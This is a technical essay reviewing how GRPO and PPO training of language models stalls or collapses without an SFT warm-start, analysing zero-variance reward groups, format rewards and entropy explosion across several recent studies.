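Suppose each of $g$ rollouts independently has a probability $p$ of success, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $\bar R$ be the group's mean reward. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the variance within the group is $\bar R(1-\bar R)$, because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. The mean of $\bar R$ over many groups is $p$, and the mean of $\bar R^2$ is $p^2+p(1-p)/g$, so the expected variance is

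$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{g}=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}.$$

When the variance is zero, GRPO's formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). All $g$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^g$ and all succeed with probability $p^g$. The remaining groups are mixed, and only they provide a signal. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Expected variance | All fail | Mixed |
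|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.017 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 0.140 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 98% | 0.017 | almost never | 14.9% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to choose which problems should receive full-strength GRPO updates. At success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups are mixed.

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, the average squared advantage equals the expected variance. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group, so the average over all groups equals the share that are mixed. When the success rate drops from 20% to 2%, the average squared advantage falls by a factor of 5.6 in GRPO and 8.2 in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes up for some of the lost signal, but it doesn't help in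 groups without a success.

Real training sets are usually worse than the table implies, because success rates differ between questions. If a tenth of the questions have a 20% success rate and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but 92% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no successes. Larger groups help when successes are uncommon but not extremely rare. At a 2% success rate, going from 8 rollouts to 64 cuts the share of groups with no successes from 85% to 27%, but at one success in 10,000, 99.4% of groups of 64 would still have none.

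*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that when all responses in a group earn the same reward, only the KL term remains. At the start of training, this term has no gradient either, because the policy and the reference are the same model. A model whose responses always tie should therefore stay unchanged, unless the run also includes something like an entropy bonus. Ties can explain why a model fails to improve, but a model usually gets much worse only when some signal pushes it in the wrong direction.

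The problem can also be hard to notice. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves may look stable even though the model has stopped learning from the updates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct rollout across checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found that it correlated strongly and negatively with relative performance ($r=-0.86$). Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a weaker model fails more problems regardless of the cause.

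### GeneralPoints without a warm-start

Chu and colleagues normally ran SFT before RL, but they also tried PPO directly on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which they describe as a base model. The task was the text version of their card game GeneralPoints, in which the player must write an equation that uses each of four cards once and equals 24. None of the RL-only runs improved.

The prompt asked for a JSON object containing the cards, their numerical values and a formula. A correct equation scored 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total −1, an equation with numbers that were not on the cards −2, and any other illegal equation −3. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback and could try again, for up to five attempts in total. In principle, this scale lets a weak model improve in steps, because a legal equation with the wrong total scores higher than an illegal one.

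The base model usually wrote long, rambling responses from which the scorer could not extract an answer. In the failed response that Chu and colleagues print, the model proposes a brute-force search in Python and runs out of space before finishing the program. The prompt also gives face cards contradictory values, first 11, 12 and 13 and later 10. That would make a correct formula harder to write, but it doesn't explain the missing JSON.

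The variance formula does not apply directly here because PPO does not compare rollouts within a group. PPO can still stall in a similar way. If every response earns −3, PPO's reward-predicting network soon predicts −3, and no response does better than expected.

This failure was partly due to the scorer. Zhao and colleagues ran the code that their models wrote, so a finished Python solution could earn a reward, whereas in GeneralPoints it could not. The RL-only runs therefore don't establish whether the model lacked the arithmetic or only the format, though they do show that it could not learn the format from this reward.

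Chu and colleagues conclude only that SFT is necessary when the starting model does not follow instructions. They say this does not contradict DeepSeek's success without SFT, because the starting models differ. DeepSeek-V3-Base was also a base model, so the relevant difference is whether a model sometimes produces an answer that the scorer can read. Chu and colleagues add that RL also failed to rescue a model after excessive SFT, and they call for more research into when SFT helps.

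The responses did not converge on a few outputs, so this failure is not mode collapse. The model followed the format instruction poorly from the beginning, so the failure is not a loss of instruction following either. The warm-start served here to make answers readable, which may take only a handful of examples.

### Adding a correct answer to failed groups

If missing successes are the problem, supplying one should restart learning. *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with image captions, geometry problems and chest X-rays. The paper calls the starting model "pre-trained", but its 70% score on IF-Eval suggests it was the instruction-tuned release.

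For each question, the model wrote five responses. A second language model gave each one a reward of 1 if its similarity to a reference answer was at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. When all five failed, the method replaced the least probable response with the reference answer. The group's rewards then had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the reference answer received an advantage of +2 and each failed response −0.5. The method thus adds a supervised example to the RL update only until the model can succeed on its own.

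CIDEr in the table measures how closely the responses match reference texts. The IF-Eval scores are from after caption training.

| Method | CIDEr, captions | CIDEr, X-rays | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.226 | 0.0002 | 70.4% |
| GRPO | 0.270 | 0.0003 | 74.1% |
| SFT | 1.017 | 0.090 | 34.1% |
| SFT, then a GRPO variant | 0.992 | 0.090 | 41.2% |
| S-GRPO | 1.011 | 0.090 | 73.9% |

Ordinary GRPO's reward curve stayed almost flat, while S-GRPO nearly matched SFT on both tasks. SFT halved the IF-Eval score and RL afterwards recovered little of the loss, but S-GRPO avoided the drop.

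In another of their runs, the similarity threshold was 0, so every response should have earned a reward of 1, every group should have tied, and the model should not have changed. Its caption score was close to the untrained model's, at 0.242, but its IF-Eval score was 74.2%, almost four points higher than the untrained model's. The similar gains for GRPO and S-GRPO in the table may therefore be noise. The drop after SFT is far too large to be noise.

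Restoring the signal is not always enough. A similar method failed for Hao, Jin and colleagues' tool-calling models. Their tasks lasted up to 30 turns, while Yan and colleagues' task required one short answer, which is probably much closer to what the model would write itself.

### Business process diagrams

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The models wrote JSON, which a program converted into BPMN, a standard notation for tasks, events and the points where a process splits or rejoins. The need for SFT varied with the model and the reward.

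The warm-start was three epochs of SFT on 1,552 examples. RL then ran for one epoch on the same examples, with four responses per description. It used GSPO, which is similar to GRPO but computes the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token.

In the main version of the reward, an invalid diagram earned −1. A valid one earned the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- Syntactic quality covers 16 rules, such as closing every split with a matching join.
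- Pragmatic quality covers 15 measures of readability and favours small, simple diagrams.
- Semantic quality covers seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

With this reward, Llama reached a syntactic quality of 0.926 after SFT and RL but only 0.664 with RL alone. The gap of 0.262 equals about four of the 16 rules. The RL-only scores clustered tightly around their average, which suggests that the model made similar mistakes whatever process it was describing.

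Qwen did not need the SFT warm-start. Its syntactic quality was 0.888 with it and 0.875 without, a difference that could easily be chance, and its semantic quality was 0.032 higher without it. Rombach and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already handle the format and that SFT tied it to the patterns in the training examples. The two models differ in both size and family, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

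For Llama, they propose that the RL-only model's candidates were all so poor that ranking them produced only noise. The model still receives a training signal in this case, but a trivial difference in quality can affect training as much as the difference between failure and success. If four diagrams earn 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 0, 0 and 1.

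But the finished RL-only model produced enough to grade, with valid diagrams for 88 of the 105 test descriptions, compared with 36 for Llama after SFT alone. The reward offers a simpler explanation for why it settled there. The model's valid diagrams earned about 0.70 on average, so replacing an invalid diagram with a valid one gained about 1.7 points. Improving that diagram to the warm-started model's average of 0.82 would add only another 0.12. A simple layout that is reliably valid earns most of the available reward, even if it breaks several rules. Rombach and colleagues don't report Llama's scores before training, so this explanation is hard to check.

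The result also depends heavily on the reward. The experiments covered six versions of the reward, with one training run for each starting point. The table gives Llama's results, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105.

| Reward | Syntactic quality, SFT then RL | Valid | Syntactic quality, RL-only | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 102 | 0.664 | 88 |
| Equal weights, separate code | 0.869 | 101 | 0.839 | 39 |
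| Equal weights, invalid earns 0 | 0.917 | 99 | 0.850 | 76 |
| Extra weight on syntactic quality | 0.662 | 82 | 0.769 | 26 |
| Extra weight on pragmatic quality | 0.871 | 82 | 0.836 | 83 |
| Extra weight on semantic quality | 0.801 | 38 | 0.867 | 93 |

The gap of 0.262 appears only in the first row. With the other five rewards, RL-only Llama scored between 0.769 and 0.867. When syntactic quality had extra weight, the warm-started model fell to 0.662, almost the same as the RL-only model's score in the first row. When semantic quality had extra weight, the RL-only model did better than the warm-started one and produced more than twice as many valid diagrams. On average across the six rewards, SFT raised syntactic quality by 0.037 and the number of valid diagrams by about 16.

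The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, computed by two separate pieces of code. Their RL-only results still differ by 0.175 in syntactic quality and by 49 valid diagrams. Chance differences between runs could therefore account for much of the 0.262. The significance tests do not rule this out, because they compare the outputs of two trained models and cannot measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

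The quality scores also exclude invalid diagrams, so the 0.839 in the second row covers only the 39 descriptions on which the model succeeded. If each invalid diagram counts as −1, as it does in the reward, that run averages −0.34 on the test set, while the supposedly collapsed run in the first row averages +0.42. The warm-started model in the first row averages +0.77, so SFT still helped there, but the RL-only run with the worst syntactic quality was far from the least useful.

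The clearest case of convergence on one pattern was in Qwen after SFT. When invalid diagrams earned 0 instead of −1, the warm-started model's syntactic quality settled at 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002, while its pragmatic quality rose to 0.964. Rombach and colleagues conclude that the model was applying one compact template to every description. The scores alone do not prove this, because different diagrams can break the same number of rules, but such uniformity would otherwise be surprising. With the −1 penalty, the same warm-started model kept more variety. They think this is because a model that must produce valid diagrams for many kinds of process cannot rely on one template. RL-only Qwen's syntactic quality was 0.784 without the penalty and reached 0.928, the highest in the study, with extra weight on semantic quality.

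### Rewards that can grade almost anything

A scorer that accepts any text avoids the GeneralPoints problem. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recommend products. Given a user's history, the model writes an assessment of each of 20 candidates. A small network attached to the model's last layer converts each assessment into a number, and sorting these numbers produces the ranking. The network can score even badly formatted text, so every ranking receives a grade.

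The reward was NDCG@10. With one correct item among the candidates, this equals $1/\log_2(k+1)$ if the item is in position $k$ of the top ten and zero if it is lower. First place earns 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. A random order would average 0.23.

| Training | Musical instruments | Movies and TV | Video games | Advertising platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the scoring network only | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
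| RL-only, whole model | 0.541 | 0.562 | 0.515 | 0.709 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.564 | 0.581 | 0.596 | 0.818 |

In all four domains, RL-only training did far better than chance and than training the scoring network alone. Omitting the SFT warm-start lowered performance by about 0.02 in two domains, 0.08 in video games and 0.11 on the advertising platform. There was no sign of a collapse, although Zheng and colleagues don't measure how varied the written assessments were.

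The SFT apparently also improved the model's judgement or its internal representations, as well as the format of its output. Its examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and each contained an initial analysis, a check for mistakes and a conclusion. Zheng and colleagues kept only the examples that reached the right decision. The warm-started model kept some of the benefit even when the RL prompt told it to give only its decision. It scored 0.758 on the advertising platform, higher than the RL-only model that wrote out its reasoning.

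The update rule also helps, because it multiplies each change by the reward itself, without subtracting a group average. Equal rewards therefore do not cancel as they do in GRPO. However, the updates are noisier, since the rule makes even mediocre rankings more probable.

A warm-start can still matter when part of the reward depends on a behaviour that the model rarely shows. In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to check the results of image tools such as object detectors. One part of their reward gave +1 if the model wrote "re-examine" and then answered correctly, −1 if it wrote the word and answered wrongly, and 0 if it never used the word. If no rollout in a group contains "re-examine", they all score 0 on this part, whether their answers are right or wrong. The 4,000 SFT examples taught the model to write the word whenever it began to check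 itself, so that RL could reward the checks that worked.

The instruction-tuned model scored 72.6% on CVBench, a test of counting and spatial understanding, before this training and 77.9% after SFT. RL with rewards for only accuracy and format raised the score to 79.2%. Adding rewards for self-correction and for locating objects accurately raised it to 83.8% in the full system, ReVISE-3B. Most of the gain from RL therefore depended on the extra rewards, one of which relied on behavior learned during the warm-start.

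The content of the SFT examples also mattered. Cheng and colleagues also trained the 3B model on examples without tools, after which it scored 82.8% on CVBench. Standard GRPO then lowered its accuracy to 72.9%, about where the untrained model had started. On the 7B model, the same sequence raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.3%.

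## Eight formatting examples before reinforcement learning

In GeneralPoints, the Llama model needed SFT mainly so that the scorer could read its answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how little SFT this takes. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a base model, on the GSM8K word problems. It reached 35.00% accuracy with GRPO alone and 69.30% when GRPO followed SFT on eight very short examples, even though all eight contained wrong arithmetic. They conclude that SFT supplies the form of a response and RL supplies its function, meaning the reasoning. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second.

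### A wrong sum in the right layout

One of the wrong examples has these three parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 655 + 115? |
| Reasoning | The sum of 655 and 115 is 655 + 115 = 26. |
| Final answer | 26 |

The correct sum is 770. In the training data, tags enclose the question and the reasoning, and four hash signs come before the final answer. Misra and colleagues call such examples "form-only" because they show the layout of a response but not how to solve a word problem. They made sets of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples, with two versions of each set, one with correct sums and one with wrong sums. After SFT on one of these sets, they ran GRPO on the GSM8K training questions with eight rollouts per update and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

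The accuracies below are pass@2, the share of the 1,319 test questions that the model answers correctly at least once in two attempts.

| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct worked solutions from GSM8K | 60.71% |
| Eight correct form-only examples | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong form-only examples | 69.30% |
| Best set of correct form-only examples | 69.82% |

The RL-only run may have made no progress. The untrained model scored 21.99% on a single attempt, which is equivalent to between 22% and 39% on two attempts, depending on how its successes were spread across the questions. The RL-only result falls within that range.

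But with 32 attempts per question, the RL-only model reached 80.1%, and no warm-started model beat it by ten points or more. A collapsed model would gain little from extra attempts because it would keep giving the same response. The RL-only model could solve most of the questions, but unreliably, so its problem was not mode collapse.

Some of the unreliability may have come from formatting. The evaluation program accepted only an exact match after the hash signs at the end of a response, so a correct number anywhere else counted as wrong. Misra and colleagues describe the RL-only responses as poorly formatted, but they don't report how many lacked a readable answer. The 35% therefore reflects both reasoning and formatting errors. Rescoring the same responses with a program that accepts the answer anywhere would separate the two.

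SFT may also not be the only way to teach the layout. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, RL with a format reward often did as well for the 1B model. Misra and colleagues say only that their reward depends on the outcome, and they didn't test whether a format reward could replace the eight examples.

### 361 versions of the worked solutions

For the larger part of the study, Misra and colleagues introduced controlled errors into worked solutions from GSM8K. To choose realistic errors, they first examined 601 wrong responses from a trial GRPO run. They found six common types: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operation, a wrong number from the problem, an unnecessary step and a missing step. About 94% of the responses contained at least one.

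A program then inserted one type of error into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. In one problem, six students have brown eyes and black hair. They are half of the brown-eyed students, who are two-thirds of the class. The correct solution computes 6 × 2 = 12 and then 12 × 3 / 2 = 18. Replacing the division with a multiplication makes the last step 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, and the program changes the final answer to 72.

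The settings varied in four ways:

- the type of error (six options)
- its position, in the first or last equation (two options)
- whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong (three options)
- the share of solutions affected, from 10% to 100% (ten options)

That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 settings, and the undamaged solutions make 361.

Before GRPO, average accuracy fell from 43.61% with correct solutions to 13.80% when every solution contained an error, and the worst setting scored about 0.04%. After GRPO, the average was close to 60% regardless of how many solutions contained errors, and the worst setting was only 1.83 points below the result for correct solutions.

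The recovery is striking, but the low scores before GRPO exaggerate how much reasoning the models had lost. The most harmful examples paired correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. A model trained on them could work out that there are 18 students, print a different number after the hash signs and score zero. GRPO would then only have to teach the model to copy its own result, which is much easier than teaching it to solve the problem.

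The correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO was close to zero, ranging from −0.063 for one attempt to 0.0002 for 32. With 361 settings, a correlation would have to be about 0.10 in either direction to be statistically significant. The lack of correlation adds little to the finding that the models recovered. GRPO brought nearly every setting to about 60%, leaving differences small enough to be mostly chance, which accuracy before RL cannot predict.

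All 361 settings also kept the layout intact, so they show only that errors in the examples did little lasting harm when the layout was right. None tested correct reasoning with a wrong layout, which would be the natural companion experiment.

### Whether wrong sums are better than correct ones

Eight wrong examples led to a result 8.37 points higher than eight correct ones. The bad arithmetic probably isn't the reason. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.9 points, so the two trained models did differ in accuracy. However, Misra and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so the difference might not appear again if they retrained the models.

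Other studies indicate how much GRPO results vary between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5B model with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.46 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found 0.90 points on average for a 0.6B model and 1.70 on the MATH benchmark. Even at 1.70, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.4, so a gap of 8.37 would be rare.

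But those figures mainly measure variation in the RL stage. With eight examples, a batch size of four and four passes through the data, SFT here consisted of only eight updates, so it could matter much more than usual which examples the program generated and in what order the model saw them. The layout may be especially sensitive to this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model with three seeds and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points, while the share of responses without the requested answer line varied from 3% to 41%.

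The other form-only runs also suggest that the wrong sums didn't help. Wrong examples beat correct ones at only two of the six sizes, 8 and 64. At the other sizes, correct examples matched or beat wrong ones, by at most 1.06 points. The run with eight correct examples was the only one of the twelve form-only runs that didn't beat every one of the 361 GSM8K settings. The odd result is therefore probably that run's 60.93%, not the 69.30% with eight wrong examples, which is also the best of the six runs with wrong examples. Repeating both eight-example runs with several seeds and fresh sets of sums would settle the question, and each GRPO run took only about three GPU-hours.

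The advantage of form-only examples over full solutions is more consistent, but its cause is unclear. The full GSM8K set had 6,913 examples and required about 6,900 updates, compared with eight for the smallest form-only set. Misra and colleagues suggest that both the detailed solutions and the longer training limited what the model explored during RL. Training on only eight worked GSM8K solutions would show whether the content or the amount of SFT made the difference, but they did not try this.

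### Where the reasoning came from

OLMo-2-1B had already trained on a lot of grade-school mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the data for mid-training, the last phase of base-model training. The data includes the GSM8K training questions with their solutions, 6.48 billion tokens of synthetic problems derived from TinyGSM, and 17 billion tokens of instruction data. The developers drew smaller mixtures from this material, and the 1B version trained on 50 billion tokens of it, according to its model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GSM8K training problems as known examples of the training data for OLMo 2 models, including the 1B version.

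The model had therefore already seen solutions to the questions used in GRPO training. This doesn't invalidate the test results, because the test questions were separate, but it casts doubt on Misra and colleagues' claim that RL "independently discovers" the reasoning. RL may instead have made the model use methods from mid-training more reliably, much as it amplified answer formats from pretraining in *Echo Chamber*.

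Examples that taught only the format were not enough for a base model that lacked the necessary reasoning behaviours. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) used PPO to train the base models Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown. Without a warm-start, Llama reached about 30% and Qwen about 60%. Llama caught up when it was first given SFT on examples that showed how to check work and back out of dead ends. These examples worked equally well when their solutions were wrong, which agrees with the result for OLMo-2-1B. But examples with an empty reasoning section, or one filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30% to 35%. Training on empty reasoning also made Qwen stop trying the useful behaviours it already had.

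*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward was 0.1 for the correct tags and 0.9 for the correct answer. On Sudoku, RL-only training levelled off at 0.1, which means the model learned to use the tags but not to solve the puzzles. RL reached 28.9% after SFT on solutions that each contained five wrong turns and corrections, and 14.4% after SFT on solutions with no wrong turns. On Countdown, one wrong turn per example led to 69.7% and none to 38.9%, even though all the examples shared a layout. The Sudoku results were erratic, with 0% for both one and ten wrong turns, but the Countdown pattern also appeared in a 7B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model.

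Cai and colleagues then shuffled their best examples so that each question came with the reasoning and answer for a different one. The formatting was still perfect, but RL barely improved the reward on Countdown or on Arc 1D, a pattern puzzle, and soon stalled. Incorrect solutions that were matched to their questions had prepared the model for RL about as well as correct ones on nearly every task.

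The difference is probably that a wrong solution still depends on its question. The incorrect sum of 655 and 115, for example, repeats the numbers from the prompt. Shuffled examples train the model to write something unrelated to the prompt, which destroys the input dependence that Wang and colleagues measured in agents. The amount of SFT may also matter, since eight shuffled examples might do little harm. But a warm-start with the right format can leave the model worse prepared for RL.

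SFT therefore needs to supply what the starting model lacks. OLMo-2-1B mostly needed a readable layout on GSM8K, while Llama on Countdown and Qwen on Sudoku needed a way to search for the answer.

### What a small base model leaves open

An instruction-tuned model has already learned to format its answers, so eight more formatting examples may add little. Cai and colleagues found that RL alone improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on most of their eight tasks, and that SFT on solutions generated by an earlier RL-trained model brought only a modest further gain. An instruction-tuned model can have the reverse of OLMo's problem and lose a format it already knows. Hao, Jin and colleagues' tool-calling model lost its working format during RL, and we can't learn how to prevent that from an experiment on acquiring a format.

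Misra and colleagues also tested only one layout, so a high score doesn't show that the model follows format instructions. The same is true of R1-Zero's tags. Form-only SFT might make a model less responsive to requests for other formats, and accuracy on GSM8K would not reveal this.

Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025) gives scores for instruction-tuned versions of the same model after SFT, direct preference optimization and RL. GSM8K accuracy rose from 52.1% to 59.0% to 68.3%, and the instruction-following score on IFEval rose from 50.5% to 67.1% to 70.1%. These figures are not comparable with the pass@2 results, and the later stages used different data and rewards. A direct comparison would run Misra and colleagues' GRPO on the SFT version, with and without the eight examples, and then measure IFEval. This would show whether form-only SFT helps a model that already follows instructions.

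### Developers' advice on format

Developers have reached similar conclusions about format from experience, usually without a controlled comparison. *WinDOM* (2026) describes training a 2B model to find items on a computer screen. Without a warm-start, GRPO failed because format errors dominated the early reward, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. With a warm-start, the best GRPO model's accuracy on the main test varied by only 0.9 points across three seeds.

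In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write a list of criteria before each answer. About 20% of its responses initially broke the required format. To avoid using RL steps to fix this, they first ran SFT on 5,000 examples from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model. They kept a format reward during RL, with a weight of 0.2 out of 1.

A 20% failure rate makes SFT convenient but probably not necessary. On average, more than six of every eight rollouts would be readable, so RL would have had many usable rollouts to learn from, unlike in GeneralPoints. Yu, Xu and colleagues don't report an RL-only run, which would show how many steps SFT saved. Their examples also taught the model more than formatting, since the average score on three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 53.2% after SFT. RL then raised it to 57.9%.

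The firmest advice comes from *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two models that reason about images. It strongly recommends that a model fully learn the output format during the warm-start instead of relying on RL to teach it. It warns that combining format and correctness rewards may destabilise training if format errors are frequent.

The report doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a response earns one point for the right format and another for a correct answer, which the scorer can read only if the format is right. In a group of eight, suppose four responses are malformed, three are well-formed but wrong, and one is correct. Their advantages are −0.90, +0.54 and +1.98 respectively, so the three wrong answers together receive almost as much reinforcement as the correct one. If all eight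 had the right format, the seven wrong ones would each get −0.38 and the correct one +2.65. The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore larger if the model learns the format first.

The GLM developers agree only partly with Misra and colleagues about the quality of the examples. They found that RL still worked after SFT on noisy data with inconsistent formatting and repetitive reasoning, and that a two-point advantage from longer SFT disappeared after RL. But clean examples made RL more stable and led to better final results, while large amounts of meaningless reasoning sometimes caused training to collapse. Misra and colleagues suggest that developers could filter SFT data less strictly for correct reasoning. The GLM results support tolerating some errors, but not removing the filter.

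The GLM reward also avoids one weakness of a fixed format bonus. The model must put its final answer between special markers when a question has a checkable answer, but using those markers on an open-ended request earns a minimal reward. A model that always writes the markers loses reward on open-ended requests, so it has to learn when to use them.

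## Search agents and multi-round reasoning: collapse with rising randomness

RL without a warm-start can also end in entropy explosion, in which the model becomes too random instead of too predictable. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, saw this in two identical runs on mathematics problems. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, saw it in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Both papers recommend a warm-start, but Qian and colleagues found that a warm-start on examples from a large model could leave RL unstable when one on examples from a small model did not.

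### Two runs that improved and then collapsed

InftyThink+ trains a model to reason in rounds. In each round, the model reasons for up to about 6,000 tokens and then writes a summary. The next round starts with only the question and that summary, which keeps the context short. The model finishes by writing a conclusion instead of another summary.

The usual recipe starts with a warm-start of three passes through 114,000 reasoning examples, followed by GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward for correct final answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues report in an appendix that when they skipped the warm-start, reward and benchmark accuracy rose during the first half of training. Then the reward fell sharply, entropy shot up, and accuracy dropped on MATH500 and even more on the AIME competitions. A second run with the same settings failed the same way. With the warm-start, the reward rose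 steadily and entropy stayed low.

The repeat run is unusually good evidence that the collapse was not due to chance, since few comparisons of RL with and without a warm-start include one. The collapse also wasn't just a side effect of random sampling during training, because accuracy still fell on the benchmarks when the researchers sampled at a lower temperature and excluded the least likely tokens.

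### The model and format in those runs

The appendix does not name the model, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is more likely than Qwen3-4B-Base, the other model in the paper. The appendix says that the settings match the main experiments, and other appendices use that phrase for the 1.5B model. However, it introduces the experiment by discussing a "purely pretrained base model", which would fit Qwen3-4B-Base. The 1.5B model is not a base model in the usual sense, because DeepSeek had already trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. If the 1.5B model collapsed, the runs skipped only an additional SFT stage, and the earlier one did not prevent the collapse.

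The collapsed runs almost certainly reasoned in one pass, so they are not direct evidence that the multi-round format is unstable. The appendix argues that reasoning in rounds needs a warm-start, but its figure captions describe "vanilla RL", and elsewhere in the paper "vanilla" means ordinary reasoning in one pass. A model without the warm-start could hardly have used rounds, because the prompt contains only the question and the summary tags are new tokens that the model first sees during SFT. If a response has no summary, the rollout ends there.

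A warm-start did not guarantee stability either. Yan, Jiang and colleagues normally gave the warm-started model slightly less reward for correct answers that took more rounds. With a limit of five rounds, a correct answer in three earned 0.84. When they changed the formula so that the same answer earned 0.6, accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks collapsed near the end of training.

### How randomness can feed on itself

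Neither paper identifies which updates raised entropy, but the way GRPO computes updates suggests a possible feedback loop. When some rollouts in a group fail, the update makes their tokens less likely and other tokens more likely, including some that make no sense in context. If the penalized tokens were likely before the update, entropy rises. A more random policy makes more format errors, so more rollouts fail and the model receives more of these updates.

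Once every rollout fails, only a KL penalty could still pull the model back. Qian and colleagues used a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the objective in *InftyThink+* has no KL penalty.

Long responses are especially vulnerable because each token adds a small chance of error. The table shows the probability that a response contains no stray token, assuming errors are independent. The two longer lengths are the response limits in *Plan Before Search* and the one-pass version of *InftyThink+*.

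| Chance of a stray token at each position | 100 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 30,720 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 73.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 12.9% | practically 0% |

A change from 0.01% to 0.1% would barely affect a short answer but would damage most long ones. The table overstates the danger for ordinary reasoning, since a model can often recover from an odd word. It can't recover so easily from an error in a tag or search query that a program has to read.

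Later steps also depend on what the model wrote earlier. One question in *Plan Before Search* asks which American actress and comedian studied alongside the acting teacher Doreen Cannon. The model's first search found a passage that named the right person, Anne Meara. The model was supposed to extract the useful evidence, but it only repeated its sub-question. Its next search returned a passage about a different person, Dyan Cannon, and the model gave her name as the answer. The response then broke down into fragments of words and symbols.

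Because GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage, a sensible plan becomes less likely if a later step ruins the answer. Qian and colleagues excluded the text that the search engine returned from the update because the model didn't write it. That text made up 76.1% of the tokens in their rollouts.

In *InftyThink+*, a poor summary can harm every later round because the model no longer has access to its earlier reasoning. Yan, Jiang and colleagues tested how much the summaries mattered by replacing them with another model's. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before RL, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% after RL. RL had apparently taught the model to write summaries that suited the way it continues its reasoning.

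Yan, Jiang and colleagues also trained warm-started models with limits of three, five and ten rounds. Entropy fell in all of them, so a long protocol does not always lead to an entropy explosion.

### Three failures on the same planning task

Qian and colleagues wanted an agent to plan before it searched. For a question with several parts, the model first lists sub-questions. For each one, it reasons, searches and condenses the results, which the paper calls refining. It then gives a final answer. The plan is meant to keep the agent from drifting. An agent without a plan was asked for the 2012 club of the player who won the 2007 Ballon d'Or. It put both years into one query, found pages about later awards, and answered "Lionel Messi". The agent with a plan first identified the winner as Kaká and then found his club, Real Madrid.

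The reward was the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. If there was no overlap, the model could still earn up to 0.1 for the right format and 0.1 for reasoning that matched its plan.

Four runs used this reward with no SFT. In three, an earlier stage of RL had already taught the model to refine. In the fourth, the model started with planning. The reward column gives the paper's "critic score", which is presumably the average reward, since GRPO has no critic network.

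| Starting model | Earlier RL on refining | Entropy | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | yes | fell smoothly from about 0.5 to 0.1 | rose to 0.69 | stable |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | yes | started near 0.06 and stayed there | no sustained gain | prior collapse |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | yes | steady for about 50 steps, then rose above 2.5 | collapsed | entropy explosion |
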